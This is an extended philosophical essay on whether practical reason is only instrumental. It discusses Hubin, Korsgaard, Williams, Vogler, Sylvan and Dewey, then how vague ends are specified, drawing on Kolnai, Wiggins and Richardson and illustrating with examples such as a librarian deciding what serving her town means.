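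Decision theorists usually require that a person's preferences be consistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might start with C, pay a dollar to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She would then have C again and three dollars less. This shows only that her preferences don't fit together, which isn't a criticism of any particular end. She could fix the inconsistency by changing any one of the three preferences, and the requirement gives her no reason to change one rather than another.

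Even this criticism depends on how we describe what she wants. Hubin imagines a man at a spa who pays a dollar to enter the Jacuzzi, another for the sauna, another for the pool and another to return to the Jacuzzi. Nobody thinks he is irrational, because he wanted a turn in each. Hubin uses the case against economists who define a person's preferences by his choices. On that definition, we could always find preferences that made sense of what someone did, so nobody could ever fail to maximise their own utility.

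### How far the view can stretch

On an instrumentalist view, people can have reasons to change even their final ends. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. Achieving it would take so much effort that she would achieve nothing else. She knows it is hopeless, but she keeps trying as long as she wants it. Her other ends therefore give her a reason to stop wanting it if she can. Hubin accepts that her final end is irrational in this sense but denies that it could be irrational in itself.

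Fehige goes further and says that the prospect of fulfilling more desires is the only rational guide to changing them. He challenges his critics to find a change of desire that is rational but offers no prospect of more fulfilment. Some of them worry that on his view people should change their projects whenever easier ones come along. Fehige answers that this would rarely be worthwhile, because new projects call for new skills, tools and friends, and enthusiasm wears out after many changes. Where these drawbacks are absent, he thinks people should change their desires.

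Bernard Williams gave deliberation a larger role. In "Internal and External Reasons", he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could motivate him to do it. In an example Williams took from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because the men of the family have always been soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if nothing Owen cares about could lead him to enlist, he has no reason to, whatever his family say.

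For Williams, deliberation includes much more than finding causes. People can work out how to combine several aims, for instance by pursuing them at different times, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. Someone who wants entertainment can specify that aim by deciding what would make an entertaining evening. Imagination can also give people new desires. Little of this fits Russell's definition unless we use "means" in its wide sense. Williams excludes reasons that a person could not reach from any of his present motivations.

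According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams later began to use "internalism", his term for his view, to mean that reasons can differ fundamentally from person to person. An alcoholic has a reason to lock up his drinks cabinet and throw away the key, but a virtuous person does not.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, objects that doubts about whether reason alone can motivate people depend on doubts about what reason can require. If reason did require something of everybody, Hume's and Williams's arguments could not show that rational people would be unmoved by it. We can't tell whether Owen could reach a decision to enlist by sound deliberation until we know what makes deliberation sound, which is what the two sides disagree about.

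Candace Vogler defends a version of instrumentalism that does not rely on desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks instrumentalism must contain a real insight to be so widely accepted, but that its defenders have weakened it by stating it as a claim about states of mind. She starts from actions instead. Almost any action we care about has steps that lead to its completion, and each step makes sense as a means to completing the action or as a part of it. She calls this kind of reason for taking a step "calculative."

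Vogler claims that whenever, or almost whenever, a person has a reason to do something, she has a calculative reason to do it, though she may have other reasons too. A cook may also make a salad for pleasure, but that reason can guide her only if what she does is a way of getting the salad made. Calculative reasons don't depend on other reasons in the same way, because people can tie their shoes without any larger idea of what is good. Vogler thinks we can dismiss criticism of our pleasures, but not the criticism that what we are doing won't achieve our aim. She concludes that someone can be wicked without being irrational.

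Vogler's argument explains well why nobody who acts can ignore means, but it gives less support to the claim that reason leaves ends alone. Even if every action needs a calculative order, people could still reason well or badly about which actions to undertake. She answers that the other kinds of reason are optional and vary from person to person, but a consideration that someone is free to ignore may still bear on whether their end is worth pursuing.

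### Whether the instrumental principle can stand alone

Few philosophers doubt that a rational person must take the means to her ends, but Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks what makes this a requirement. She concludes that reason can require this only if it also requires us to have certain ends.

Part of her argument is that a principle cannot guide people if they cannot violate it. Suppose, as she thinks Hume believed, that a person's end is whatever he wants most, and that his actions show what that is. If a man says he wants to get fit but stays on the sofa, then he wanted most to stay on the sofa, and he chose an effective means to that end. He would have followed the principle whatever he did, so it gave him no guidance.

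To leave room for mistakes, the instrumentalist has to distinguish a person's ends from what he actually pursues. Korsgaard considers two ways to do this. We could say that his ends are what he has reason to want, but this would make ends open to rational assessment. Or we could say that his ends are what he "really wants", but then we would need a further principle that he ought to pursue what he really wants even when something else tempts him. Korsgaard points out that this principle isn't about means.

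Hubin replies that it is easy to distinguish ends from conduct. Amelia, for example, keeps saying things that provoke her mother, but she does not want a quarrel. He also denies that ends need reasons, and explains how this is possible with an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is legally valid if it meets the criteria in the legal system's most basic rule, but that rule is itself neither valid nor invalid, because people simply accept it. Hart compared the rule to the standard metre bar in Paris, which was the final test of all measurements in metres, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correct. Similarly, Hubin says, an act is rationally advisable if it is properly related to the agent's ultimate ends, but those ends are themselves neither advisable nor inadvisable.

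This position is consistent, and Hubin acknowledges its uncomfortable implications. When he says that someone has a reason to act, he means only that the act would best promote that person's ends, and he would urge a committed Nazi to act against such reasons. A violinist who wonders whether to keep playing can use Hubin's kind of reasoning to learn how each choice would affect her other ends. If she asks whether those ends are worth pursuing, he can only refer her to still other ends. The comparison with law shows only that reasons could work this way.

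"You ought to exercise" may apply only to people who want to be healthy, but Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that the principle behind such advice, that one ought to take the means to one's ends, applies unconditionally to every rational being. If so, the instrumentalist already accepts one requirement that does not depend on anybody's desires, and needs to explain why there could not be others. *Against All Reason* replies on behalf of desire-based views that there is no such requirement. People would have to be able to violate it, and we would have to be able to reasonably expect them to meet it, and the paper finds no requirement that passes both tests.

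Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, raises a different problem for Korsgaard. On her view, choosing an end involves accepting a principle on which one has reason to pursue it. But people often pursue ends that they think are bad, and do so intelligently. Wallace gives the example of how skillfully many people procrastinate. If this skill is a kind of rationality, then people can reason well about means without endorsing their ends, as instrumentalists hold.

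*Practical Nihilism* describes Korsgaard's strategy as a two-sided attack on instrumentalism. A nihilist about practical reason thinks there are no reasons for action. Korsgaard holds that any argument that takes us from nihilism to instrumentalism will also take us further, to reasons that do not depend on our desires. In the other direction, a nihilist can use any instrumentalist objection to those further reasons against reasons to take means. This shows at most that instrumentalism is unstable. Korsgaard accepts the further reasons because she thinks nihilism is not a real option, but *Practical Nihilism* argues that it is. The paper's evidence includes premodern doctors, who cared a great deal about curing patients but hardly checked whether their treatments worked.

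### Sylvan's challenge to means-end rationality

Korsgaard accepts that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan argues that means-end rationality has no special status. He uses "instrumental" in its ordinary sense. For example, a person reasons instrumentally if she intends to bring about peace, believes that disarmament would help, and so intends to pursue disarmament as a means.

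Sylvan says that much of what philosophers call means-end reasoning does not fit this pattern. Someone who builds a toy house for fun does not lay each block as a means to building the house, because laying the blocks is already building it. He counts buying the blocks as a precondition rather than a means. A man who knocks on a door because he respects his housemate's privacy may simply see that respecting it involves knocking, without trying to produce a state of affairs in which people respect privacy.

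Sylvan thinks something has gone wrong when people treat their own actions purely as means. His example is factory workers who see no value in their work and do it only for the incentives. They have to manipulate themselves into acting, and he doubts that reason could require this kind of alienation. He proposes that rational action gets its unity from what people act for the sake of. Someone who values equality and liberty may form the intention to treat others as democratic equals for the sake of those values, and then work out what that involves.

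An instrumentalist who uses "means" in the wide sense can accept most of what Sylvan says about blocks and preconditions. The point about alienation is harder to judge, because a man who does a dull job to feed his children may find the work meaningless and still have an excellent reason to do it. More importantly, Sylvan assesses actions by the agent's own ultimate values, and he allows that an act can be rational relative to values that face conclusive objections. If he is right, reason does not rank means the way instrumentalists suppose, but this does not show that people can reason about their ultimate values.

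### What a challenger has to show

Aristotle's regress argument gives instrumentalists some support, since every deliberation has to start somewhere. But according to *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, the view dominates mainly because philosophers have not seen a clear alternative. Critics of instrumentalism need a convincing example of a person changing an end for a reason that is not just service to another end they already hold.

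To change an end for a reason, a person has to consider something that counts for or against pursuing it. A drug that made someone enthusiastic about stamps would give her a new end but no reason for it. Amelia does have a reason to give up her hopes for her mother, but it comes entirely from her other ends. Schmidtz argues that people can adopt final ends because having those ends serves their other ends, and an instrumentalist can accept that too.

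It is harder to say which ends a person "already holds". Fehige discusses an example from the philosopher Henry Richardson, in which a politician plans to help homeless people to impress voters. Thinking it over, he sees how appalling their situation is, becomes disgusted at the idea of using them, and ends up wanting to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says the politician has adopted a new final end by deliberating. Fehige says he has discovered an end he had all along, because we desire whatever would please us if we pictured it fully. Fehige asks in what sense we ever desired something if simply looking harder at it could change that desire.

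But a child can want to be a vet until she learns what vets do all day, and it seems odd to say that she never wanted it. Fehige's reply also makes the challenge impossible to meet, since any end a person reached by careful thought would count as one she already had. It is fairer to count only the ends she was already pursuing. By that standard, the politician's new end need not serve any of his old ones, and it may lose him votes. The challenger still has to show that what the politician saw about homeless people's lives gave him a reason to help them, and did not just cause him to start caring.

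## Dewey: how examining the means changes the end

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people change their ends for good reasons all the time. He thought philosophers overlook this because they imagine that a person settles on an end before looking for means. Dewey held that people choose ends and look for means together, so someone who carefully examines what an aim would require, and what would follow from achieving it, often adopts a different aim. He was a pragmatist, which means roughly that he judged ideas by what happens when people act on them, and he wanted to judge ends the same way.

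### From a blocked activity to an aim

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey says that people mostly act from habit and impulse, and start to deliberate when something stops them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. At first she only hesitates and feels uneasy. Then possible aims occur to her, such as jumping across or building a bridge.

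Dewey calls deliberation a "dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing courses of action. The walker can imagine falling into the ditch without coming to harm. By picturing each course, she also learns what she needs to find out, such as whether she can jump that far or whether there is a log nearby. If she finds a good log, her vague aim of getting across becomes the aim of dragging it to the narrowest part of the ditch and walking over it. But if the only log is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side, the lake seems less attractive, and she may decide to stay where she is.

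Dewey's deliberator chooses when she hits on something that lets her act again. She already had preferences before then, and Dewey says people deliberate because they have more preferences than they can satisfy. Aristotle's doctor, by contrast, has one end and lacks only a means to it.

A choice reached in this way can be unreasonable, as when one attractive object fills the imagination and drives out everything else. Dewey calls a choice reasonable when it takes account of all the competing habits and impulses, though usually in an altered form. For example, a man who is both angry with his brother and fond of him may picture shouting at him, then picture saying nothing, and find that he wants to tell his brother calmly what is wrong. Dewey concludes that deliberation is rational to the degree that it "flexibly remakes old aims and habits".

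### Ends-in-view

Dewey calls an aim of this kind an end-in-view, meaning the idea of an end as a person uses it to guide what she is doing now. Dewey (1938), in *Means and Ends*, a reply to an essay by the revolutionary Leon Trotsky, distinguishes this idea from the outcome by pointing out that a man's idea of the house he is going to build is not the house. The idea is itself a means, because he uses it to direct the building. He can also revise it when he discovers that the ground is too soft for a cellar.

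In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey says that a wish becomes an end-in-view only when people study how to bring it about. His example is flying, which remained a fancy until people studied how a bird, although heavier than air, stays up. Similarly, many people must have wished for light without the trouble of oil and lamps before Edison worked out how to produce it. Dewey thought that most moral ideals are still wishes, because the people who hold them have not studied how such results come about.

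Dewey also thought that ends grow out of activity. People threw things before they had any targets. They noticed where the things landed, liked some of the results, and set up targets to make throwing more interesting. Activity also continues after someone achieves an end. A sailor who reaches harbour has a cargo to unload and another voyage to prepare. Dewey later called this the continuum of ends and means, in which every end a person achieves is also a means to, or at least a condition of, what she does next.

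### Prizing and appraising

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), his later account of value, Dewey distinguishes prizing something, or holding it dear, from appraising it, or judging its worth in relation to other things. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, stresses that prizing is something people do. Dewey measures how much a person prizes an end by the care she takes over the means to it, regardless of how precious she says it is.

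The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction between prizing and appraising with ice cream. A child who jumps up and down at the sight of a cone is prizing it. A woman who discovers that ice cream gives her a stomach ache has to appraise it. She could give it up, take pills with it, or buy a lactose-free kind. She finds that pills would be a nuisance and that the lactose-free kind tastes just as good, and this appraisal leads her to prize the lactose-free kind instead.

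She could not have reached this result by appraisal alone, because she had to care already about the taste and the stomach ache. Dewey accepts that judgement at some point runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear". But he adds that a person can merely prize something on one occasion and appraise it on another, as the violinist did with her music and her family life.

Dewey makes three claims that are easy to confuse. He argues that nobody can sensibly value an end apart from the means to it, that the content of an end changes as a person examines the means, and that no end is final in any lasting sense. A reader could accept any one and reject the other two.

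### Burning down houses to roast pork

Dewey borrows a comic tale from the essayist Charles Lamb to show that we cannot value ends apart from means. A house burns down by accident with pigs inside. People searching the ruins touch a pig and scorch their fingers. They put their fingers in their mouths to cool them and discover that they like the taste. From then on, they get roast pork by shutting pigs in a house and burning it down.

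Dewey argues that if an end has its value apart from the means, there is nothing absurd about this. These people wanted roast pork and they got it. Their behaviour looks ridiculous only when we consider the pork together with what they lost to get it and the other ways they could have cooked it.

An instrumentalist can explain the absurdity more simply. The villagers also want somewhere to live, and a small fire would roast a pig just as well. Nothing in the story suggests that pork is worth less than they thought. They must value it somewhat before they know the best way to cook it, or they would have no reason to look for a better way.

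So Dewey is right about deciding to pursue an end, but not about valuing one. Someone can sensibly judge that a cure for a disease would be very good even when nobody has any idea how to find it. But she can't sensibly decide to spend her savings on the search without asking what it would involve. Aristotle allowed for both attitudes by separating wish from choice. Dewey tends to dismiss the wish as a daydream, but nobody would have started studying birds without it.

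Dewey is more convincing about side effects. An act has many consequences, and in *Human Nature and Conduct* he accuses people of picking out the one they like, calling it "the end", and using it to justify whatever they do. He compares them to someone who holds a finger close to his eye and concludes it is larger than the mountain behind it. A lie that saved a man's soul would still damage trust, as lies usually do. Dewey suspects people avoid looking at the other consequences because they half know what they would find.

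An instrumentalist can agree with all of this, since the neglected consequences matter to people because of other things they want. But the formula for expected utility takes a list of outcomes as given, and Dewey describes how people leave outcomes off the list.

### Whether she would still want it if it were free

The claim that challenges instrumentalism is that people's ends change as they examine the means. If this is true, and people make these changes for reasons, then they reason about ends whenever they plan carefully.

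The instrumentalist replies that the person has only learned how hard and risky the end is to reach. Suppose the walker values being at the lake at 10 and expects the effort and risk of the trip to subtract 4. Going is then better than staying by 10 − 4 = 6. At the ditch, she raises the amount subtracted to 12 because of the log and the bear. Going is now worse than staying by 2, so she gives up. She has stopped pursuing the lake, but she still values being there at 10.

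We can tell the two kinds of case apart by asking whether she would still want the original aim without the burdens of getting there and the unwanted after-effects, if it were otherwise the same. If she wouldn't, her end has changed. Otherwise, she has only learned about those burdens and after-effects. The walker would presumably go to the lake if there were a sound bridge over the ditch and the bear were gone, so her end has not changed.

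The same applies to the ice cream example. If ordinary ice cream stopped giving the woman a stomach ache, she would presumably be as happy to eat it as before. Lactose-free ice cream is a new end-in-view for her, but she wants it as a painless way to get something she already wanted.

Another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a man buying a suit, illustrates Dewey's view better. The man usually buys cheap, durable suits and pays little attention to style. Now he needs one for job interviews, and he expects to earn much more if he gets the job. Dewey argues that the weights the man usually gives to price, durability and style may be wrong for this new situation, so he can't just add up how much he already cares about each. He has to work out what the weights should be by looking at the actual suits and thinking about what he needs one for. As a result, he may come to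 prize style more than he did.

This may still be a matter of means. If he wants a stylish suit only to impress an employer, he has just learned how to get the job. To test this, suppose he already has the job and can have either suit for free. If he goes back to the durable one, he never came to care about style for its own sake. If he takes the stylish one because he now likes dressing well, he has acquired a new end.

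The test should ask whether the person would want the end *as much as before*, because an end can weaken without disappearing, as when something worth 10 to her comes to be worth 7. We also have to leave in place any effort that is part of the end. A woman who wants to climb a mountain will turn down a free helicopter ride to the summit, but her end has not changed, because the ride would not give her the climb she wanted.

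Even when the answer is no, the end that changed may have been only a means to a further end that did not change. Suppose the walker hears that the lake is polluted. She would no longer go there even if there were a bridge, but she only wanted to go there to swim, and she still wants to swim. The test therefore has to be repeated for the further end.

A change of end doesn't have to involve reasoning, either. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He would now refuse them as a gift, so he passes the test for a changed end. He changed it because of what he found out about the means, but the height of the vine is no evidence about how the grapes taste.

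Some cases do seem to support Dewey. Imagine a retired teacher who wants a boat to fish from, can't afford one, and starts learning how to build one. He finds that he loves the work, from choosing the timber to fitting the joints. Halfway through, a neighbour offers him a sound boat for free. By then he has lost interest in fishing, and he declines because he would rather go on building. He can also say what makes boatbuilding worth doing, which the fox could not do for his opinion of the grapes. This fits Dewey's view that people can come to prize a tool or a piece of work for itself. If what the teacher found is a reason to build boats, and not just a cause of his enjoyment, then examining the means has led him by reasoning to a new end. But this is much less common than learning what an end would require us to give up, and Dewey's account does not clearly distinguish the two.

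### Goals and plans

Critics have accused Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan for reaching it. The walker's goal is to reach the lake, and her plan is to cross by the log. When the log turns out to be too narrow, she needs a new plan but can keep the same goal. If "end-in-view" covers both, then examining the means does change the end, but only in the trivial sense that it changes the plan.

This criticism is largely fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dewey uses even the word "desire" for something closer to an intention, a purpose or a plan. His distinction between the outcome and the end-in-view doesn't help, because it separates what a person achieves from what she has in mind, and she has both her goal and her plan in mind.

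The reply to Trotsky shows how much of Dewey's method works without any change of goal. Trotsky had written that a means is permissible if it really leads to the liberation of mankind. Dewey accepts this standard but complains that Trotsky does not apply it. Trotsky derived the class struggle from a supposed law of history, so he saw no need to examine what the struggle would produce. Dewey compares him to a doctor who deduces the only route to health from a law of biology and sees no need for further study. Dewey takes the liberation of mankind as the given end and asks for a "free and unprejudiced search for the means", which an instrumentalist could also ask for.

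Still, the vaguer a goal is, the harder it is to separate from the plan for reaching it. It is easy to say whether the walker has reached the lake, but much harder to say what would count as the liberation of mankind. Someone working out how to liberate mankind will probably have to decide, along the way, what liberation means.

### Whether any end is final

Dewey uses the phrase "endless ends" to argue that no ends are fixed and self-enclosed, because new activities keep producing new consequences, and these give people new aims.

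If "final" means last in time, Dewey is obviously right, as the sailor in harbour shows. But an end pursued for its own sake, like the child's jigsaw puzzle, need not come last. The finished puzzle will have effects, and it may teach her patience, but it isn't a means to patience *for her*, because she isn't doing it to become patient. The continuum of ends and means is therefore a fact about causes, and we can learn little from it about what people pursue things for.

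Critics similarly argue that Dewey fails to dissolve the distinction between instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it leads to, and intrinsic value, which it has in itself. They also deny that means and ends depend on each other equally. The walker wants the log so that she can cross, but she doesn't want to cross for the sake of the log. People also often value the means less than the end, as when they have a tooth drilled. And some means form no part of the end they serve, such as the scaffolding that builders use to put up a house and then take down.

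McDonald thinks Dewey never meant to abolish intrinsic value. He cites passages in which Dewey calls enjoyments values "in and of themselves" and says that people strive for ends because they believe the ends have value of their own. On this reading, Dewey objects only to ends that stand outside all activity and are exempt from criticism. Sweets are enjoyable in themselves, but they rot the teeth, so a person still has to ask how far to pursue the enjoyment.

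This makes Dewey's position more believable and less radical. If people value some things for their own sake, they have final ends, and an instrumentalist can say that appraisal only balances these ends against one another. Dewey's remaining claim is that no end is permanently immune from examination. That seems right, but an end can survive examination. A father may think hard about what loving his children requires of him and still love them for their own sake until he dies.

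Dewey's hostility to fixed ends also left him needing a way to say that one solution to a blocked activity is better than another. McDonald finds that Dewey uses growth for this purpose, as an inclusive value that guides choices from one situation to the next. Growth in this role is at least close to a final end. Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, says that Dewey struggled with the role of final ends for most of his career and never satisfactorily settled it. Richardson blames Dewey's "powerful philosophical prejudices" and argues that the problem can be solved while keeping the main themes of his pragmatism.

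Part of that solution is to stop thinking of a final end as a stopping place or a quantity to maximise. On Richardson's account, truth can be a final end that guides how a scientist inquires, without her trying to accumulate as many true beliefs as possible. Richardson also points out that deliberation can start from a particular difficulty, as Dewey insisted, and still involve general ends, because an end-in-view may be a general end that someone has made specific to her situation. A teacher whose class has stopped listening may care about educating her students for its own sake, but not know what educating them would involve this term until she has looked into what is going wrong.

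## Specification: making a vague end definite enough to act on

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, invested about half a billion francs in an automated transport system called Aramis. A passenger would enter a destination and ride there without changes or stops. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) imagines a commuter who hears this description and says we should build it. Millgram says the right answer is "build what?" Nobody can ask suppliers to bid on a part until the people in charge have finished deciding what they want and someone has decided what the parts are.

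The woman walking to the lake needed a way across the ditch, but she knew what being at the lake would amount to. The commuter's enthusiasm for Aramis doesn't settle what Aramis would be, such as whether strangers would share a car or how many stations there would be. Until someone answers such questions, the end is too vague for anyone to look for a means to it.

Suppose a town council asks a librarian to make the library serve the town better and has nothing more definite in mind. If she takes this to mean lending more books, she will buy popular novels, drop the fines and fill the reading room with shelves. If she takes it to mean providing a place to study and meet, she will replace the shelves in the reading room with tables and open in the evenings. There isn't space for both, so until she decides, she can't tell whether more shelves would help or get in the way.

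Some steps make sense even while an end is vague. The librarian can mend the leaking roof, which would help on either version of her end, and she can ask people in the town what they need. The backers of Aramis could hire engineers. But steps that make sense however the end turns out soon run out, and then someone has to make the end more definite.

### Kolnai on what choosing a means involves

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of his 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". He argued that people choosing among means are already weighing how each one would affect their other aims.

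Suppose the librarian has settled on more borrowing as her aim and is comparing ways to achieve it. Dropping the fines would cost her the money that pays for the children's story hour. Taking out the tables would leave schoolchildren with nowhere to work. Advertising on the buses would avoid both problems but bring in fewer borrowers. If these options differed only in how many loans they produced, she could hand the problem to a statistician. She has to deliberate because she also cares about the story hour and the schoolchildren.

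Kolnai is right about most hard choices of means, but his conclusion can mean two things. Richardson (1994), in *Ends in deliberation*, notes that an end may only frame a problem for the person deliberating, or may itself be open to deliberation. An instrumentalist can say that the librarian's aims only frame her problem, since she already cared about each of them to some degree and is now adding up the gains and losses.

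To answer this, Kolnai needs cases where the weights don't exist beforehand, and such cases are easy to find. The librarian may never have asked herself how many loans a story hour is worth, and there may be no answer until she thinks about this library and these children. If so, she settles something about her ends when she chooses. Even then, she has assumed from the start that more borrowing is what the town needs.

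### Wiggins on what would count as the end

Wiggins puts that question at the centre of practical reasoning. In his essay on Aristotle, first published in 1976, he argues that outside technical work people usually start with a vague description of what they want, such as an interesting holiday. The hard part is working out what would count as having it in the circumstances. They look for means afterwards, and if they find no acceptable ones, they may have to look for a different specification.

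Wiggins thinks we work this out by appreciating the situation, which means noticing which features of it matter and which of our concerns they bear on. Suppose the librarian spends a week looking around. She sees teenagers doing their homework on the steps of the bus station, learns that the last café closed in the spring, and notices that the people who borrow books seem content with what they find. She wasn't thinking about loneliness or crowded flats when the council's letter came, but they now seem to her to be what the town most needs help with. She decides that a better library would give people a place to sit down together.

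When she sees the teenagers doing homework on the steps, she learns something about what serving this town would consist in. This is a different sort of evidence from the causal fact that dropping fines raises borrowing. She could have studied the causes of borrowing for years without learning what she learned from seeing the teenagers.

Jagannathan's dissertation on Aristotle contrasts ends of this kind with ordinary practical problems. A man who needs a covering will probably look around him, but he can start listing coverings at once because he already knows what a covering is. Someone who wants to act well has to look at his circumstances before he can list anything. Health and safety are like acting well in this respect, because what health is for a patient depends on her body, and what safety is on a voyage depends on the conditions.

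It also follows that a specification can be mistaken. Wiggins takes Aristotle to hold that we wish for the good because we think it good, not the other way round. If serving the town were whatever the librarian decided to call by that name, she would have had no reason to spend a week working out what it meant.

The weakness of this account is that nobody can easily check another person's appreciation of a situation. A second librarian might walk the same streets, see how few houses have books, and decide to lend more. Wiggins has no rule for deciding between the two librarians, and does not think there could be one.

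### Richardson's definition

Henry Richardson tried to define exactly how the definite version of an end must relate to the vague one. He first defined the relation for norms (rules and principles) in a 1990 paper on solving concrete ethical problems. *Specifying ends* (Richardson 1994) extends it to ends and presents it as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means.

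The definition uses the idea of a norm's "absolute counterpart", which is the same norm read as holding in every case without exception. Richardson needs this because he thinks the norms and ends we start with need not hold in every case. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out three of the conditions from the 1990 paper, and Nordgren (2023), in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, supplies another, which comes first in this list. A norm or end P specifies another, Q, if:

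1. P and Q are of the same type. For example, a specification of a requirement must be a requirement and not a permission.
2. Everything that satisfies the absolute counterpart of P also satisfies the absolute counterpart of Q.
3. P adds substantive detail to Q, about what someone is to do, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom, or about how they are to pursue or conceive the end. Changing "all" to "some", or just making an exception, is not enough.
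4. The added detail is relevant to Q.

Let Q be the librarian's aim of making the library serve the town better, and let P be her aim of doing so by giving people a place to study and meet. Both are aims for her to achieve. If she achieves P, she has achieved Q. P adds detail about how to achieve Q, and the detail is relevant because providing such a place is one way a library can be useful to people. If she added that she would do it in honour of her aunt, that detail would fail the fourth condition.

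Taken literally, "more books borrowed" fails the second. Borrowing would go up if the staff checked out a hundred books every evening and returned them in the morning, but the town would be no better off. The phrase is a specification only if it is short for "serve the town better by getting more books borrowed".

Putting the original words back in, however, makes the second condition very easy to meet. "Serve the town better by doubling the fines" meets it too, even if no librarian could ever serve the town better that way. Richardson's definition therefore helps to check whether someone has kept her original end, but foolish specifications can satisfy it too.

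People can specify the same vague norm in conflicting ways. Nordgren's example is the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that decision-makers who face a serious threat should act without waiting for better information. The Swedish commission that reviewed the country's response to COVID-19 thought Sweden should have followed this principle early in 2020. Nordgren takes this to mean that Sweden should have temporarily closed places such as restaurants and shopping centres and banned entry to the country for a time. But the commission was not convinced that extended or repeated lockdowns were necessary, while many other countries imposed lockdowns as a precaution.

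For Nordgren, a specification has to remove ambiguity, by settling which *kind* of threat or action the principle is about, and vagueness, by settling what *degree* is enough. The librarian settles the kind when she chooses studying and meeting over lending, but she still has to settle the degree by deciding how many evenings a week the library should open.

Furlan objects that Richardson wants a specification to do two incompatible things. It has to preserve the old norm, since whatever satisfies the new one must satisfy the old, but it is also supposed to resolve conflicts between norms by changing their content. The librarian's case involves no contradiction, because she still aims to serve the town and has only ruled out some ways of doing it.

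The objection has more force against prohibitions. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* retells a case of Richardson's in which the parents of a severely malformed newborn sincerely want the doctors to let the child die by withholding food and fluids. One norm at stake is that it is generally wrong to kill innocent persons. Suppose a doctor narrows this norm so that it no longer covers a child in this condition. If withholding food counts as killing, letting the child die would conform to the new norm but breach the old one, read without exceptions. Richardson's second condition therefore suits ends better than it suits the moral rules he first had in mind, because narrowing an end leaves fewer ways to satisfy it, while narrowing a prohibition leaves more.

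Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, argues that specification, once spelled out, looks much like legal deduction. The librarian could set out her thinking that way: she is to serve the town better; a place to study and meet would serve this town better; so she is to provide one. But she spent her week arriving at the second premise, and she did not deduce it from anything the council told her.

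The librarian will also never finish specifying her end. Furlan cites H. L. A. Hart's view that rules stated in language are always partly open, so people need judgement to apply them. If a brass band asked to rehearse in the reading room, for example, the librarian would have to decide whether that was the kind of meeting she had in mind. Furlan argues that no finite set of principles could cover every case in advance, so specification can't make judgement unnecessary. But to order furniture, the librarian only needs an end definite enough to guide that choice.

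### Causal means, constituents and replacements

Specifying an end is easy to confuse with three other things the librarian might do.

| Step | Example | If she succeeds, is the town better served? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a causal means | Advertising on the buses to bring people in | Perhaps, but they may find nothing they want |
| Naming a constituent | Counting a homework club as part of a better library | Partly |
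| Specifying the end | Aiming to serve the town better by giving it a place to study and meet | Yes, because she can't achieve the new aim without achieving the old one |
| Replacing the end | Aiming to win a design prize instead | Only by luck |

Specifying an end is different from naming one of its constituents. Even a definite end has constituents, as a sonata has measures, and naming one may do little to make a vague end definite. The librarian may be sure that a homework club belongs in a better library but have no idea what else does. She specifies the end by deciding what she will count as achieving it. She can also add a limit, such as spending no more money than she does now, though this limit is not part of the service the town receives.

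People often replace one end while specifying another. Jagannathan discusses Richardson's example of Charlene, a college student who hopes to become surgeon-general. Charlene finds that she would have to cheat in organic chemistry to have any chance of getting into medical school. She won't do it, and she realises she doesn't want to earn the respect of people who would. She settles on law, having done much better in history and philosophy than in science. A legal career is not a more definite version of being surgeon-general, so she has replaced that end. But if she wanted a fulfilling career all along, she has kept that wider end and specified it differently.

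Jagannathan suggests a way to tell whether someone still holds the wider end. If Charlene turned out to have no scruples about wrongdoing in her legal career, we would doubt that she had ever wanted a fulfilling career rather than something like money. Her new aim is short for "a *fulfilling* legal career", and this limits what she will do to get it. By the same test, if the librarian's staff start checking out books overnight and she is delighted with the figures, she has replaced the aim of serving the town with "more books borrowed", which began as a specification of it.

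### Whether specification is a choice of means after all

An instrumentalist may say that all of this is still means-end reasoning. On this view, a place to study and meet is a constituent of serving the town, and constituents are means in the wide sense. The librarian kept the same end throughout and chose between two of its constituents, just as Schmidtz's runner chose between the road and the stationary bicycle.

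But the runner already knew that running and cycling both count as aerobic exercise, so he could compare them on other grounds, such as how each affects his knees. The librarian does not yet know whether lending more novels would count as serving this town better at all, and the phrase "serve the town better" is too vague to help her much in deciding.

Another of Jagannathan's arguments is directed at people who think Aristotle meant specification when he wrote about deliberation. For Aristotle, a means is for the sake of its end. Suppose Charlene wants a fulfilling career but also wants time for environmental activism, so she decides on a fulfilling career that isn't too time-consuming. She has made her end more definite, but it is hard to see how she could want the less time-consuming career for the sake of a fulfilling one. The same is true of the librarian's limit on spending. If the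 argument is right, some specifications are not means to the original end, even in the wide sense.

The instrumentalist can reply that these limits serve other ends, such as Charlene's activism. That seems right and probably explains many specifications, but the reply doesn't help when the person's other ends also leave the matter open.

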